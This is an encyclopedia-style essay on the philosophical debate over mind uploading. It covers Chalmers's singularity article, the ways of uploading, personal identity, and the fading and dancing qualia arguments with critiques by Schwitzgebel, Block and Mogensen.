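# Mind uploading, consciousness and survival in the philosophical debate on the singularity

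## The singularity argument and the forms of uploading

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer or other artificial hardware, and the resulting system is called an upload. The philosopher Eric Olson points out that advocates of uploading want to move existing people into computers, not just to create new people there. That ambition faces two problems that philosophers argued over long before there were computers, which are what things have conscious experience and what makes somebody the same person over time. The philosopher David Chalmers applied both problems to uploading in *The Singularity* (2010), and much of the later debate is a response to his paper.

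Chalmers's article is mainly about the singularity rather than uploading. By a singularity he means an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. A machine that surpasses humans at every intellectual task is also better at designing machines, so it can build a better machine than humans could, and that machine can do the same. Chalmers recasts this as an argument with three premises. First, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level. Second, if there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human (AI+). Third, if there is AI+, there will soon be superintelligence (AI++), at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and he makes an exception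 for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

The last part of the article concerns the place of humans in such a world. Chalmers would rather see them join the new systems as peers than die out, live apart or live as inferiors. He thinks that matching the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably mean giving up the biological brain, which leads him to uploading. Much earlier in the article, he gives brain emulation as one reason to expect human-level AI. Brain emulation simulates the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it makes a person behave. Behavior is enough for that argument because Chalmers measures intelligence there purely by what a system does, so a machine with no inner life would count. Someone considering uploading needs to know much more than how the machine would behave.

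### The article and the 2012 symposium

Chalmers came across these ideas as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University in the early 1990s. He gave a talk on them at the Singularity Summit in New York in 2009 and published the article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* the next year. Earlier discussion had taken place mostly in Internet forums and popular books. He wanted to set out the arguments premise by premise, so that anyone who rejected a conclusion would have to say which premise was false and accept the consequences of denying it.

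In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls that the symposium began at a party at the end of the 2010 Tucson conference on consciousness, where he and Chalmers agreed that the journal should invite commentaries. The commentaries filled two special issues, both published in 2012. The publisher, Imprint Academic, lists thirteen in the first.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which came out with the second issue, Chalmers counts 26 contributions in all. Nine of the authors were academic philosophers, eight were AI researchers, and the others included a physicist, an economist, a psychiatrist and two writers. About twelve of the articles deal mainly with whether a singularity, or AI, will come, and only six deal mainly with consciousness or personal identity.

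Three of those six are on consciousness. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil largely agrees with Chalmers and holds that machines that appear conscious almost certainly will be conscious. Dennett (2012), in *The mystery of David Chalmers*, sets the singularity aside and reads the article as a detective story about Chalmers' theory of consciousness. He thinks Chalmers' own arguments about replacing neurons should have led Chalmers to drop the view that physical knowledge leaves facts about experience open. Richard Brown argues against the thesis that a system's causal organization determines its experience, whatever the system is made of.

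The three commentaries on identity disagree more sharply. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *She won't be me*, holds that nobody survives even from moment to moment. In her view, a human body produces a long series of short-lived selves, each of which takes itself to be the previous one, and an upload would just produce more of them. She doubts that uploading is likely and expects people to merge with their machines gradually instead. Barry Dainton holds that survival depends on the stream of consciousness, which gradual uploading can keep going but destroying and copying a brain cannot. Schneider and Corabi (2012), in *Metaphysics of Uploading*, doubt that a person could survive either procedure.

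Two other commentators doubt that uploading can be done. Greenfield (2012), in *The singularity*, offers what she calls "reality checks" from neuroscience. Her main worry is that neurons keep changing as they adapt to new situations. According to Awret, she finds replacing neurons one by one coherent in theory but meaningless in reality. Chalmers answers that a simulation can include this adaptation and the chemistry that makes it possible, and that this adds detail but not a new kind of obstacle.

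The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggests that an exact copy of a human being might require rerunning the universe from its beginning. Chalmers replies that nobody needs an exact copy. If a simulation matches the working parts of the cognitive system to within their background noise, the upload will behave in ways the person might have behaved. He expects good simulations of individual cells and their connections by the end of this century, and allows a second century for any structure still missing and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these figures are rough guesses. His replies are good answers to the claim that uploading is impossible in principle, but they give little reason to expect it at any particular date. Matching a system to within its background noise also produces only an approximate copy, while the philosophical argument about consciousness starts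 from a perfect one.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) is an excerpt from the article that covers uploading and leaves out the argument for an intelligence explosion. Awret included the 2010 article in a book he edited in 2016.

### Ways of moving a mind

Chalmers classifies uploading partly by its timing. In gradual uploading, artificial parts replace brain parts one by one. In instant uploading, the brain is scanned and the upload activated at the same time, and in delayed uploading the activation comes later, perhaps much later. He also classifies uploading by what happens to the brain. Destructive uploading destroys the original, nondestructive uploading leaves it intact, and reconstructive uploading rebuilds the mind from records. These categories can overlap, so uploading can be both destructive and delayed.

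He describes serial sectioning as the method for destructive uploading and notes a widespread belief that something of this kind will be feasible first. A technician freezes the brain and works through it layer by layer, recording where the neurons and other relevant components lie and how they connect. This information goes into a computer model, which must also include an accurate simulation of how neurons behave, because the slices of a frozen brain mainly supply its structure. The process destroys the original brain and, if all goes well, produces a working emulation of it.

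Nanotransfer is the usual example of gradual uploading. A tiny device, perhaps a robot, enters a living brain and attaches itself to a single neuron. By monitoring the neuron, the device learns to simulate its behavior and identifies the other cells it connects to. Once the simulation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron. It may leave the cell's receptors and effectors (the parts that receive signals and act on them) in place and send the processing by radio to a computer outside the skull. The device then moves on to the next neuron. Halfway through, the brain is part tissue and part machine, and the two parts exchange signals. By the end, emulations have replaced all the neurons, and all the processing may take place in the computer.

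For nondestructive uploading, Chalmers mentions a version of nanotransfer that would leave the neurons in place. The ideal would be a scanner that works from outside the head, like functional magnetic resonance imaging but fine enough to record the activity of individual neurons and synapses. In 2010 he wrote that no such technology was on the horizon. The scenario matters to philosophers even if no one builds the scanner, because the original person still exists alongside the upload.

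In delayed uploading, someone might have their brain frozen soon after death in the hope that a later generation could scan it, though Chalmers notes that nobody knows whether freezing preserves enough information. In reconstructive uploading, there may be no brain left to scan. A superintelligent system would instead work from whatever survives, such as old medical scans, genetic material, recordings, the person's writings and other people's memories of them. Chalmers, whose example is Einstein, thinks that even patchy records might help a great deal, because the general structure of a human brain limits what could have produced them.

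The main distinction for survival is between replacing a brain and copying it. Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, contrasts gradual replacement with "scan-and-copy" uploading, which records the brain's structure and builds a new system from the record. Serial sectioning and any scanning method that leaves the brain intact are both forms of scan-and-copy. Weber argues that people can survive some forms of uploading, such as gradual replacement, but not others, such as scan-and-copy.

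The word "instant" can blur this divide. It may refer to a very quick scan followed at once by a copy, or to the limit of gradual uploading, where a surgeon speeds up the process from years to hours to seconds until artificial parts replace every part of the brain at the same moment. The second case is better called instant replacement. Chalmers reasons that if people survive slow replacement, and speed makes no difference in principle, they should also survive instant replacement.

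### Whether an upload would be conscious

Anyone considering one of these procedures will want to know whether they would survive it. Chalmers divides this into two questions, whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person as the original. The answers may differ, since the upload could be conscious but be a different person.

The debate on uploading is about phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences that feel some way to the one who has them, rather than "conscious" in the everyday senses of being awake or aware of one's surroundings. Philosophers usually explain the notion with a question that Thomas Nagel asked in 1974: what is it like to be a bat? Blackmore (2001) explains in *State of the Art* that the bat is conscious if there is something it is like for the bat. Most people would say there is nothing it is like to be a stone. The particular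 felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache of a tooth, are called qualia.

Chalmers writes that if only an upload without consciousness were left of him, then arguably he would not exist at all. At best he would exist as a zombie, which in philosophy is a being that functions like a person but feels nothing.

Watching the upload would not settle whether it is conscious, since a zombie would also say that it was. A full inspection of the hardware would not settle it either, if Chalmers is right that physical knowledge leaves facts about experience open. He cites Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows everything about the physical processes behind color vision but not what it is like to see red. Similarly, a complete physical description of a mouse does not seem to reveal what it is like to be one,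 or whether it is like anything, and there is no "consciousness meter" to test the mouse or the upload.

Philosophers have no agreed theory of consciousness, and they disagree about which kinds of system can be conscious. Biological theorists hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so no computer could have it. Chalmers names John Searle and Ned Block as sympathetic to this view. He and Dennett side with the functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on a system's causal structure, meaning which of its states cause which others and how those states connect its inputs to its outputs. On this view, human neurons have the right structure, and silicon could have it too. No one could survive as a conscious upload if the biological theorists are right. If the functionalists are right, an upload can almost certainly be conscious, and the only remaining question is whether it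 would be the same person as the original.

Functionalism in this sense is weaker than the doctrine often called functionalism, which holds that a mental state is its causal role. Chalmers is talking only about the physical conditions under which consciousness occurs in the actual world. He can therefore be a functionalist about those conditions and also a property dualist, someone who thinks that experience involves properties beyond the physical ones. Dennett finds the combination puzzling. Chalmers answers that which physical systems have experiences is a separate issue from how experience relates to those systems, and that taking a side on the first doesn't commit a person to a side on the second.

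The arguments on both sides concern an idealized upload that Chalmers calls a functional isomorph. It has a computational element for every neuron in the original brain, and each element responds to the same inputs with the same outputs as its neuron. If glial cells or structures inside the neuron turn out to matter, it has counterparts for those too. The elements affect one another in the same pattern as the originals did, and they connect to artificial or virtual eyes, ears and limbs. When an apple is in front of the upload's artificial eyes, activity passes from them through an analog of the optic nerve to an analog of the visual cortex, and so on until an artificial hand reaches out.

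A computer program could be a functional isomorph of a brain only if computation could reproduce everything the brain's neurons do. Roger Penrose thinks it could not, because the brain uses quantum processes that follow no algorithm. In discussing AI, Chalmers points out that engineers might then build an artificial brain that uses the same processes, though it would not be a program that could run on an ordinary computer. For his argument about consciousness, he assumes that functional isomorphs are possible and asks what they would experience.

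### Whether it would be the same person

Even if an upload is conscious and has experiences just like those of the original person, it may be a different person. The word "same" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Two new coins from one mint may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are still two coins. Numerical identity means being one and the same thing, and it doesn't require close likeness. A woman of eighty is numerically identical to the girl she was at six, even though her body and opinions have changed.

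Chalmers argues that consciousness is an "organizational invariant", something that any two systems with the same causal organization share, but that personal identity is not. He imagines a perfect twin whose brain and body match his own molecule for molecule. The twin is a functional isomorph of him and has the same conscious states. Yet if someone kills the twin, Chalmers lives, and if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. He might take some comfort in the twin's survival, but from a self-interested point of view he would much prefer to be the survivor. Since two different people can have the same organization, an upload that faithfully preserves the pattern of someone's brain cannot, by that alone, be guaranteed to be that person.

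The example proves only that much, because the twin did not come from Chalmers, whereas an upload would come from the brain of the person it resembles, and that history might make the difference. Chalmers considers this idea when he discusses reconstruction from records. Suppose that he and his twin have both been scanned, and that the two scans are exactly alike. An upload made from his scan has a causal link to him and none to his twin, and a defender of uploading can say that this link makes the upload him. Chalmers is also drawn to the opposite view, since it is hard to see how using one of two indistinguishable files rather than the other could produce a wholly different person.

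The example does rule out the view that a person survives wherever there are conscious states like theirs. The opposite extreme is the view that a person needs exactly the same matter to go on existing, so losing one molecule from the brain would be fatal. Chalmers suspects that nobody holds this view. Nearly everyone thinks that survival requires some connection between the earlier person and the later one, but theories of personal identity differ over what that connection is.

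Biological theorists say that a person survives only if a brain or a living organism survives intact. Psychological theorists say that survival depends on mental continuity, in which memories last and later states of mind grow out of earlier ones. As Olson describes it, an upload's mental properties would resemble yours and be caused by them, much as your mental properties today resemble and result from those you had yesterday. Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* shaped the discussion, distinguished several versions of this requirement, some stricter than others. On the narrow version, psychological continuity must have its normal cause, the continued existence of the brain. On the wide version, any reliable cause is enough, so a dependable scanner and computer might qualify.

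Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided it is related closely enough. Whether someone survives as a particular later being can therefore depend on which other candidates exist.

Supporters of the further-fact view hold that someone could know every physical and mental fact about the people involved, at every moment, and still not know who had survived. Chalmers defines the view as this claim about knowledge, though a stronger version adds that reality contains something more, such as a nonphysical self. Either version is compatible with a biological or a psychological account of when people in fact survive. The opposite, deflationary view is that there is no deep fact about survival to discover beyond ordinary relations such as memory and causation.

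In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, Chalmers reports, 34 percent accepted or leaned toward a psychological view of personal identity, 17 percent a biological view and 12 percent a further-fact view. The rest were undecided or gave another answer. The survey had no question about uploading, but it had one about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys the traveler and builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate out of new matter. Thirty-eight percent leaned toward the view that the traveler survives, and 31 percent toward the view that the traveler dies. Among those who held a psychological view, 67 percent favored survival and 22 percent death, while among those who held a biological view, 12 percent favored survival and 70 percent death.

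## The gradual replacement argument that an upload would be conscious

Chalmers' main argument that an upload would be conscious is a thought experiment in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time. Philosophers had discussed such cases since 1980, and Chalmers' *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) turned them into an argument for functionalism. He repeated it in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind* and gave a shorter version in the singularity article.

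In 1995 the debate over whether any system organized like a brain would be conscious was at a standoff. Ned Block had thought it bizarre that the population of China, if organized like the neurons of a brain, should produce a group mind, and John Searle had made a similar point about water pipes. Chalmers answers that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, and yet they do. He wanted an argument that did not start from how strange a system looks.

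In the argument, two systems are functional isomorphs if they fit the same specification of their organization and are in corresponding states at the time. Without the second condition, a sleeping twin would count as an isomorph of his waking brother. The specification lists a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the inputs and the previous states of all the parts. It also includes rules for the outputs, and it must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do.

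### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers begins by supposing that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person has no experience at all, and he tries to show that this leads to something incredible. He calls the isomorph Robot. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Robot has no experience, because it consists of silicon chips instead of neurons.
2. A series of systems leads from the person to Robot, and each differs from the one before only in having a chip in place of one more neuron. The chip does exactly what the neuron did.
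3. Every system in the series therefore has the same functional organization, and they all behave and talk alike.
4. Since the person is conscious and Robot is not, experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
5. Experience does not vanish at a single step.
6. Experience does not fade over many steps while the system's organization stays the same.
7. So the supposition is false, and Robot is conscious.

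The first chip in the series needs tiny converters that turn electrical and chemical signals from nearby cells into digital ones and turn the chip's output back into electrical and chemical signals. Once chips have replaced two neighboring neurons, the chips can exchange digital signals directly. Converters are then needed only at the edge of the silicon region, which grows until no biochemistry plays an essential part.

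Chalmers gives several reasons for the fifth premise. If one neuron could make the difference, an experimenter could make a whole field of experience disappear and return by swapping that neuron back and forth with its chip. The laws connecting brains to experience would contain a sudden break unlike anything in the known laws of nature, and any particular place for the break, such as 50 percent or 25 percent neurons, would be arbitrary. In the 2010 version, Chalmers adds that if experience disappears when a certain component is replaced, we can suppose that the component is instead replaced in ten or more smaller pieces. Experience then either fades gradually over these replacements or disappears suddenly at one of them, in which case he divides that piece too. Eventually, a defender of sudden loss has to say that replacing a tiny bit of matter inside a neuron can make the difference between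 full consciousness and none.

To illustrate fading, Chalmers imagines Joe, a system halfway along the series, watching a basketball game. Joe is still conscious, but less so than the original person was. His experience could have faded in many ways, and one that Chalmers mentions in 2010 is a loss of color, from the usual three dimensions (hue, saturation and brightness) to black and white. Suppose this has happened to Joe. One team wears red and the other yellow, but to Joe the shirts look like two shades of gray. A scarlet shirt and a crimson one of the same brightness look exactly alike to him.

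Joe's brain still responds differently to different wavelengths, because the chips do everything the missing neurons did. He puts scarlet and crimson shirts in separate piles when asked to sort them, and he praises the vivid red uniforms. If having a belief is a matter of how a system functions, he also believes what he says, since he functions just as the original person did. So Joe is badly wrong about what he is experiencing, and he couldn't discover this by paying closer attention.

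Chalmers finds this very hard to accept of someone who is conscious, attentive and perfectly rational. Experience does fade in ordinary life, as when a person falls asleep, but the person's functioning changes too. A drowsy man does not usually believe he is wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs have a poorer experience of color than humans, and they are worse at telling colors apart. In Joe's case the experience would fade while everything else about his mind worked as before. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience is as rich as the original person's, and if so there is no reason to think Robot's is any poorer.

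He presents this as an argument from plausibility, and he concedes that an opponent can accept that consciousness would suddenly vanish or fade, along with the implications. In 2010 he adds a prediction that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that those friends and relatives are conscious, and full uploads will then convince most people as well. The prediction is believable, but people's belief would not show that the uploads were conscious, because in the thought experiment friends who had lost all experience would behave just as normally.

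### Switching between a neural and a silicon circuit

If this argument works, a silicon isomorph has some experience, but it might be of a different kind. Robot might see blue where the original person sees red. The fading argument does not rule out such "inverted qualia". Someone whose colors had shifted partway to a full inversion could still experience every difference he reported, so he need not be badly wrong about anything.

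Chalmers therefore gives a second argument, which he calls "dancing qualia". He supposes that neurons produce red experiences where the chips would produce blue ones, and considers the systems in the series with 10 percent of the brain replaced, 20 percent, and so on. The ten steps from red to blue could not all be too small to notice, because the total difference is too large. At least one pair of neighboring systems must therefore have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in at most a tenth of their makeup. Chalmers takes himself to be one of the pair and calls the other Bill, whose experience he assumes is blue for simplicity.

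A surgeon now builds a copy of the silicon circuit that distinguishes Bill from Chalmers and installs it in Chalmers' head as a backup. It receives the same signals as his own neural circuit and keeps pace with it, but a switch determines which of the two affects the rest of his brain. With the switch set to the neural circuit, he looks at an apple and sees red. When he flips the switch, he becomes like Bill in every way that matters, with only an idle piece of neural tissue left over, so he should see blue. If he flipped the switch repeatedly, his experience would alternate between red and blue.

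He would not notice, because the rest of his brain receives the same signals from either circuit. The apple could go from looking red to looking blue and back while he stared at it and concentrated on its color, and he would still think nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this even less credible than Joe's error, since the change is sudden and happens in full view. He concludes that the two circuits must produce the same experience. The same argument works against absent qualia, with the colors switching between vivid and faint.

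The switch replaces only a tenth of the brain because, if it replaced half, someone could say that each flip created a new person with no earlier experience to compare. But with steps this small, the argument cannot rule out a small inversion. If no more than nine barely distinguishable shades lie between the neural red and the silicon red, every step could go unnoticed. Chalmers doubts that this loophole is real, because color experience probably depends mostly on a small part of the visual cortex, which a surgeon could replace all at once. The argument also leaves open an inversion that affects only things a person is not attending to, or one that results purely from a system's speed or distant history. Chalmers considers these possibilities coherent but arbitrary.

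Chalmers also warns that anyone who accepts dancing qualia must consider whether they occur in ordinary brains. The molecules in everyone's brain are constantly changing while the neurons go on doing the same job. If a change of material could alter experience without the person noticing, people's experiences of color might be changing all the time. Chalmers thinks we dismiss this worry because we assume that people can notice large changes in their own experience, and someone who gives up that assumption for silicon can no longer rely on it for ordinary brains.

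In 1995 Chalmers thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers had changed his mind by 2010 and now considers the fading qualia argument stronger.

### Organizational invariance

Together, the two arguments are meant to establish organizational invariance, since they imply that an isomorph has exactly the same kind of experience as the original. The thesis matters for uploading because of what it implies about computer simulation.

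Chalmers argues that if consciousness is an organizational invariant, a property that depends only on how a system is organized, then a good enough simulation of a conscious brain will be conscious. Being a computer is such a property, so a simulated computer really is a computer. Wetness depends on the substance involved, and Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. A common objection to conscious computers uses the rainstorm to show that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. This objection cannot settle whether a computer could be conscious, because it assumes that consciousness depends on substance as wetness does.

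The thesis also has consequences that Block and Searle would find absurd, and Chalmers accepts them. Tiny people could replace the neurons one by one, each doing what its neuron did, and the same reasoning would show that the resulting crowd had experiences. The people could then take over one another's tasks, recording each component's state on paper, until one worker did everything. If the causal organization survived, so would the experience, although it would not belong to the worker. A defender of uploading needs some step of this kind, because an ordinary computer would also use a few processors to do the work of billions of neurons. On some theories, this step fails because consciousness depends on biology or on the physical structure of the machine.

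### Whether experience could vanish at once

Critics have attacked both the premise about sudden loss and the premise about fading. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers wrote that sudden loss would require "brute discontinuities in the laws of nature". Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, answer that a law can be perfectly smooth and still produce abrupt results. Mogensen describes their example. Let H be the vividness of someone's experience and let L stand for the number of active neurons in their brain. Suppose that H changes over time according to the equation

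dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

When L is above −1/4, on whatever scale is in use, the equation has a steady state with H above about 0.7. Just below −1/4, that state disappears and H falls to zero. So losing one more neuron can take a person from vivid experience to none, even though the equation is continuous.

Chalmers anticipated this kind of objection in 1995, pointing out that in such systems the quantity still passes through every value in between, so the example is really a case of fading. Mogensen makes the same point about H, and adds that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys an equation like theirs. They show that a tiny cause can have a large effect on experience without any discontinuity in the laws. But they do not give a version of the replacement story in which experience goes straight from vivid to absent, and as vividness fell the person would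 have Joe's problem, even if only briefly.

Mogensen also thinks Chalmers overstates the problem with experience blinking on and off. Some evidence suggests that ordinary consciousness comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, people don't notice the gaps because they aren't conscious during them, and someone whose experience disappeared when a neuron was swapped for a chip wouldn't notice the loss for the same reason.

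### Whether a rational person could be so wrong

Most of the criticism concerns Joe. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), describes a patient whose experience shrinks as silicon replaces more of his brain. A doctor holds up a red object and asks what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say that he sees something red. In this version, the patient is right about his experience but has lost control of his body.

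Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's brain could be the thought that he is going blind. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when he was enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. For the patient to be horrified, his beliefs and desires would have to change without any change in how his brain works. Unless that can happen, Searle's patient is impossible. This reply seems right about a patient who knows he is going blind, but it does not rule out one who goes blind and sincerely believes that he can see.

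Searle also imagines a patient whom the silicon chips slowly paralyze. Chalmers says this is irrelevant because a chip that causes paralysis has failed to do what the neuron did.

People with Anton syndrome are blind but believe that they can see, and may describe the room around them. Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, and that a person with impaired reasoning may believe anything, even that he is Napoleon. Joe, however, reasons as well as anyone. Chalmers needs to claim only that a rational person whose mind is working properly cannot be so badly mistaken.

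Block, in a 2023 book that Mogensen cites, asks why we should say that Joe's mind is working properly when the processes by which he judges his own experience give completely false results. Chalmers says that these processes cannot be malfunctioning, because Joe is functionally identical to a healthy person. But a biological theorist thinks the chips have disrupted something that a functional description leaves out, so defining good health by function alone assumes part of what Chalmers is trying to prove. Mogensen thinks Block's complaint is fair, but suspects that someone could repair Chalmers's argument, because something very strange is clearly going on in Joe's case.

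Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that Joe's error should not surprise us. In his deliberately simple model, one part of the brain detects color experience by querying the visual areas at the back of the brain. If chips that produce no experience of red replace those areas, they will by hypothesis return the same signal as the neurons did, so the querying part will conclude that there is an experience of red. He compares this to a person with excellent eyesight who looks at a red tree through a device that turns its light green. The person will say that the tree is green, and nobody should be puzzled by the mistake. The same explanation covers the silicon backup circuit in the dancing argument.

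Schwitzgebel also objects that the argument is meant to convince someone who doubts that Robot is conscious, even though Robot insists that it is. That person already distrusts Robot's reports, and Joe gives the same reports and half of his brain is like Robot's. Chalmers wants the doubter to extend the trust we place in ordinary people to everyone between them and Joe, but the doubter could equally extend their distrust of Robot to Joe. Schwitzgebel agrees with Chalmers, for different reasons, that the right sort of machine could be conscious, but he doesn't think this argument should persuade anyone who started out neutral.

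The philosophy blog Vacchablogga makes a related point about evidence. Chalmers relies on the principle that no rational being with a properly functioning mind can be systematically wrong about its own experience, which he supports by saying that it holds in every case we know. But all those cases involve beings with ordinary human brains, so they equally support a narrower principle that applies only to beings who have always consisted of the usual human material. Running the experiment would not help observers choose between the two principles, because Chalmers himself predicts that the subject would report a constant shade of red whatever happened. The broader principle also does not follow from rationality in general. A person whose brain was removed overnight and connected to a computer that fed it false sensations would be wrong about everything around them but no less rational than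 before.

Chalmers could reply with his warning about dancing qualia in ordinary brains. If people's judgments can so easily fail to match their experience, it is hard to say why anyone should trust their judgments about what they feel. Vacchablogga grants that this may give theorists a practical reason to accept the broad principle, since nobody can build a theory of consciousness without relying on people's knowledge of their own experience, but a practical reason is not evidence that the principle is true. A chemist might have to make an assumption that implies a new drug is safe in order to keep developing it, but a patient would still want the drug tested.

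These objections seriously weaken the sixth premise. We know about minds only from brains like our own, so we have little basis for claiming that Joe's error would be astonishing, and in his case there is an obvious mechanism for the error. The simplicity of Chalmers' view still counts in its favor. If organization determines what people experience, the same rule applies to the original person, Joe and Robot, whereas a biological theorist has to explain why introspection works in neurons and fails in silicon. But this argument for functionalism doesn't depend on the gradual replacement scenario.

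### Mogensen's reply from vagueness and holism

The critics discussed so far accept that Joe might be wrong about his experience, and argue that this is less incredible than Chalmers thinks. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen tries to save the biological view without accepting that any conscious person is badly wrong about their own experience. He published his reply as a working paper in 2024, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Synthese* in October 2025.

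Mogensen starts from a biological theory on which each experience is a certain pattern of brain activity. The vivid experience of the basketball game, which he calls E, is a pattern that links groups of neurons across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the overall pattern stays the same, and the only thing that changes is how much of the activity is brain activity. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. The statue is a bronze of Aristotle at the beginning but not at the end, and somewhere in between it is indeterminate whether it counts as a bronze. It never becomes a bronze of Plato or a fainter bronze of Aristotle.

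Mogensen says the same about experience. At the start of the series, the person definitely has E. In the middle, it is indeterminate whether they have E, and they definitely have no other experience, so it is indeterminate whether they are conscious at all. Towards the end, they definitely have no experience. Joe therefore never sees gray or hears a muffled crowd. He has either the full vivid experience or none, and in the middle of the series there is no fact about which.

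This is supposed to avoid both outcomes that Chalmers rejects. Experience does not fade in Chalmers' sense, since nobody in the series has a dim experience and mistakes it for a bright one. Nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about what they feel. Joe may wrongly say that he is definitely conscious, but Robot says the same, and the biological theorist already accepts that Robot is wrong. Chalmers' claim that people are good judges of their own experience is based on observing people who are clearly conscious, and we have no agreed examples of borderline consciousness from which to learn how well such beings judge theirs.

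Mogensen uses supervaluationism, a standard theory of vagueness, to show that experience does not vanish suddenly either. A vague word such as "bald" could be made precise in many acceptable ways, each of which draws the line at a different number of hairs. A sentence is true if it is true wherever one draws the line, false if it is false wherever one draws it, and otherwise neither. The sentence "This system has E and the next one does not", said of any particular system in the series, is true only if one draws the line exactly there, so it is never simply true. As one moves along the series, "This system has E" is also true on fewer and fewer ways of drawing the line, so in one sense consciousness declines gradually.

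Mogensen admits that supervaluationism has an awkward consequence. Every way of drawing the line puts it somewhere, so supervaluationists must accept that experience disappears at some step, even though it is not true of any particular step that experience disappears there. Epistemicists think instead that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, replacing a single neuron takes the person from a vivid experience to none.

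Mogensen replies that even this would not be mysterious. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time, the handwriting gets fainter until there is no sentence on the page, but every legible sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow. Experiences also represent things, such as a yellow shirt, and perhaps what carries the content of an experience can decay while the content stays the same. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they mostly attend to the blue of the sky. If that is how introspection works, Joe could not notice the decay, and his failure to notice would not be the kind of massive error that Chalmers describes.

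The order of replacement raises a further problem. Suppose that the surgeon replaces all and only the neurons that encode visual information. If experience requires neurons, it is natural to think that the patient will now hear the crowd but see nothing. He will still say that he sees the game, and he will be conscious but entirely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers' argument would then work after all.

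To block this, Mogensen needs what he calls neural holism, the claim that activity in the auditory areas produces an experience of sound only as part of a pattern of brain activity that links many areas and represents the whole scene. The patient's brain is half silicon and half neurons, so its overall pattern may no longer count as brain activity. If it does count, he has the entire experience, including the sight of the game, and if it doesn't, he has no experience and does not even hear the crowd. In a borderline case, it is indeterminate whether he has the entire experience or none. Mogensen does not have to deny that people who have lost their visual cortex through injury hear normally, because the rest of their brain forms a complete pattern of brain activity that contains no visual information.

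He derives neural holism from two premises. The first is phenomenal holism, the view that the parts of a person's experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. The second is the assumption that whole experiences are brain-wide patterns and that their parts are parts of those patterns. Phenomenal holism is controversial, but it would explain why the things a person experiences at one time form a single experience, and it fits the theory that consciousness consists in making information available across the brain. Chalmers himself has defended it with Tim Bayne, although with reservations.

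Some neuroscientists reject holism. Victor Lamme thinks that activity confined to the back of the brain can produce a visual experience without any brain-wide pattern. Such an experience need not be available to the parts of the brain that report on experience, so on Lamme's theory healthy people might often be wrong about what they experience. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers' argument is in difficulty either way, because a biological theorist can escape it if holism is true, and if holism is false for Lamme's reasons, there is less reason to believe that rational people judge their experiences accurately.

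Mogensen recognizes that this dilemma has a gap, because someone might reject holism for other reasons. Geoffrey Lee has argued that even the brain-wide theory is compatible with experiences built up from independently conscious parts, and a defender of Chalmers could agree with him and still trust introspection. Mogensen thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to survive Lee's objections, but he doesn't argue the point at length.

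The other assumption, that consciousness can be indeterminate, is also contentious. Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it obvious that there is either something it is like to be a given creature or nothing. Mogensen replies that animal life evolved from single cells by small steps, and a sharp line somewhere along the way seems hard to believe. He adds that "brain activity" is plainly vague, so anyone who thinks that consciousness is brain activity should expect borderline cases. Ruling them out at the start would come close to assuming that the biological theory is false. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) includes having sharp boundaries in a list of ten features that may or may not be essential to consciousness, and holds that we cannot learn which of them are essential by introspection or by analysing the concept.

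Mogensen's position has a consequence that many people will find as hard to believe as Joe's error. In the patient with silicon visual areas, the neurons that process sound are untouched and receive the same signals as before, yet the patient may no longer definitely hear anything, because of the material in another part of his head. But Chalmers' argument depends on making every alternative to functionalism look much worse than functionalism, and Mogensen has described an alternative that is consistent, fits what we know about introspection, and has a main assumption that Chalmers largely shares. He has not shown that the biological theory is true. In the abstract of the working paper, Mogensen (2024), *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, he wrote that we should become less confident that systems very different from us can be conscious. He left that sentence out of the published abstract,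 and in the published conclusion he claims only to have exposed important weaknesses in the argument.

### Why Chalmers remains a dualist

Even if every premise is true, the argument does not show that experience is nothing more than function. It may seem to, because it implies that experience follows function so closely that no chip could alter it. Dennett thinks the argument should have led Chalmers to deny any gap between physical knowledge and knowledge of experience.

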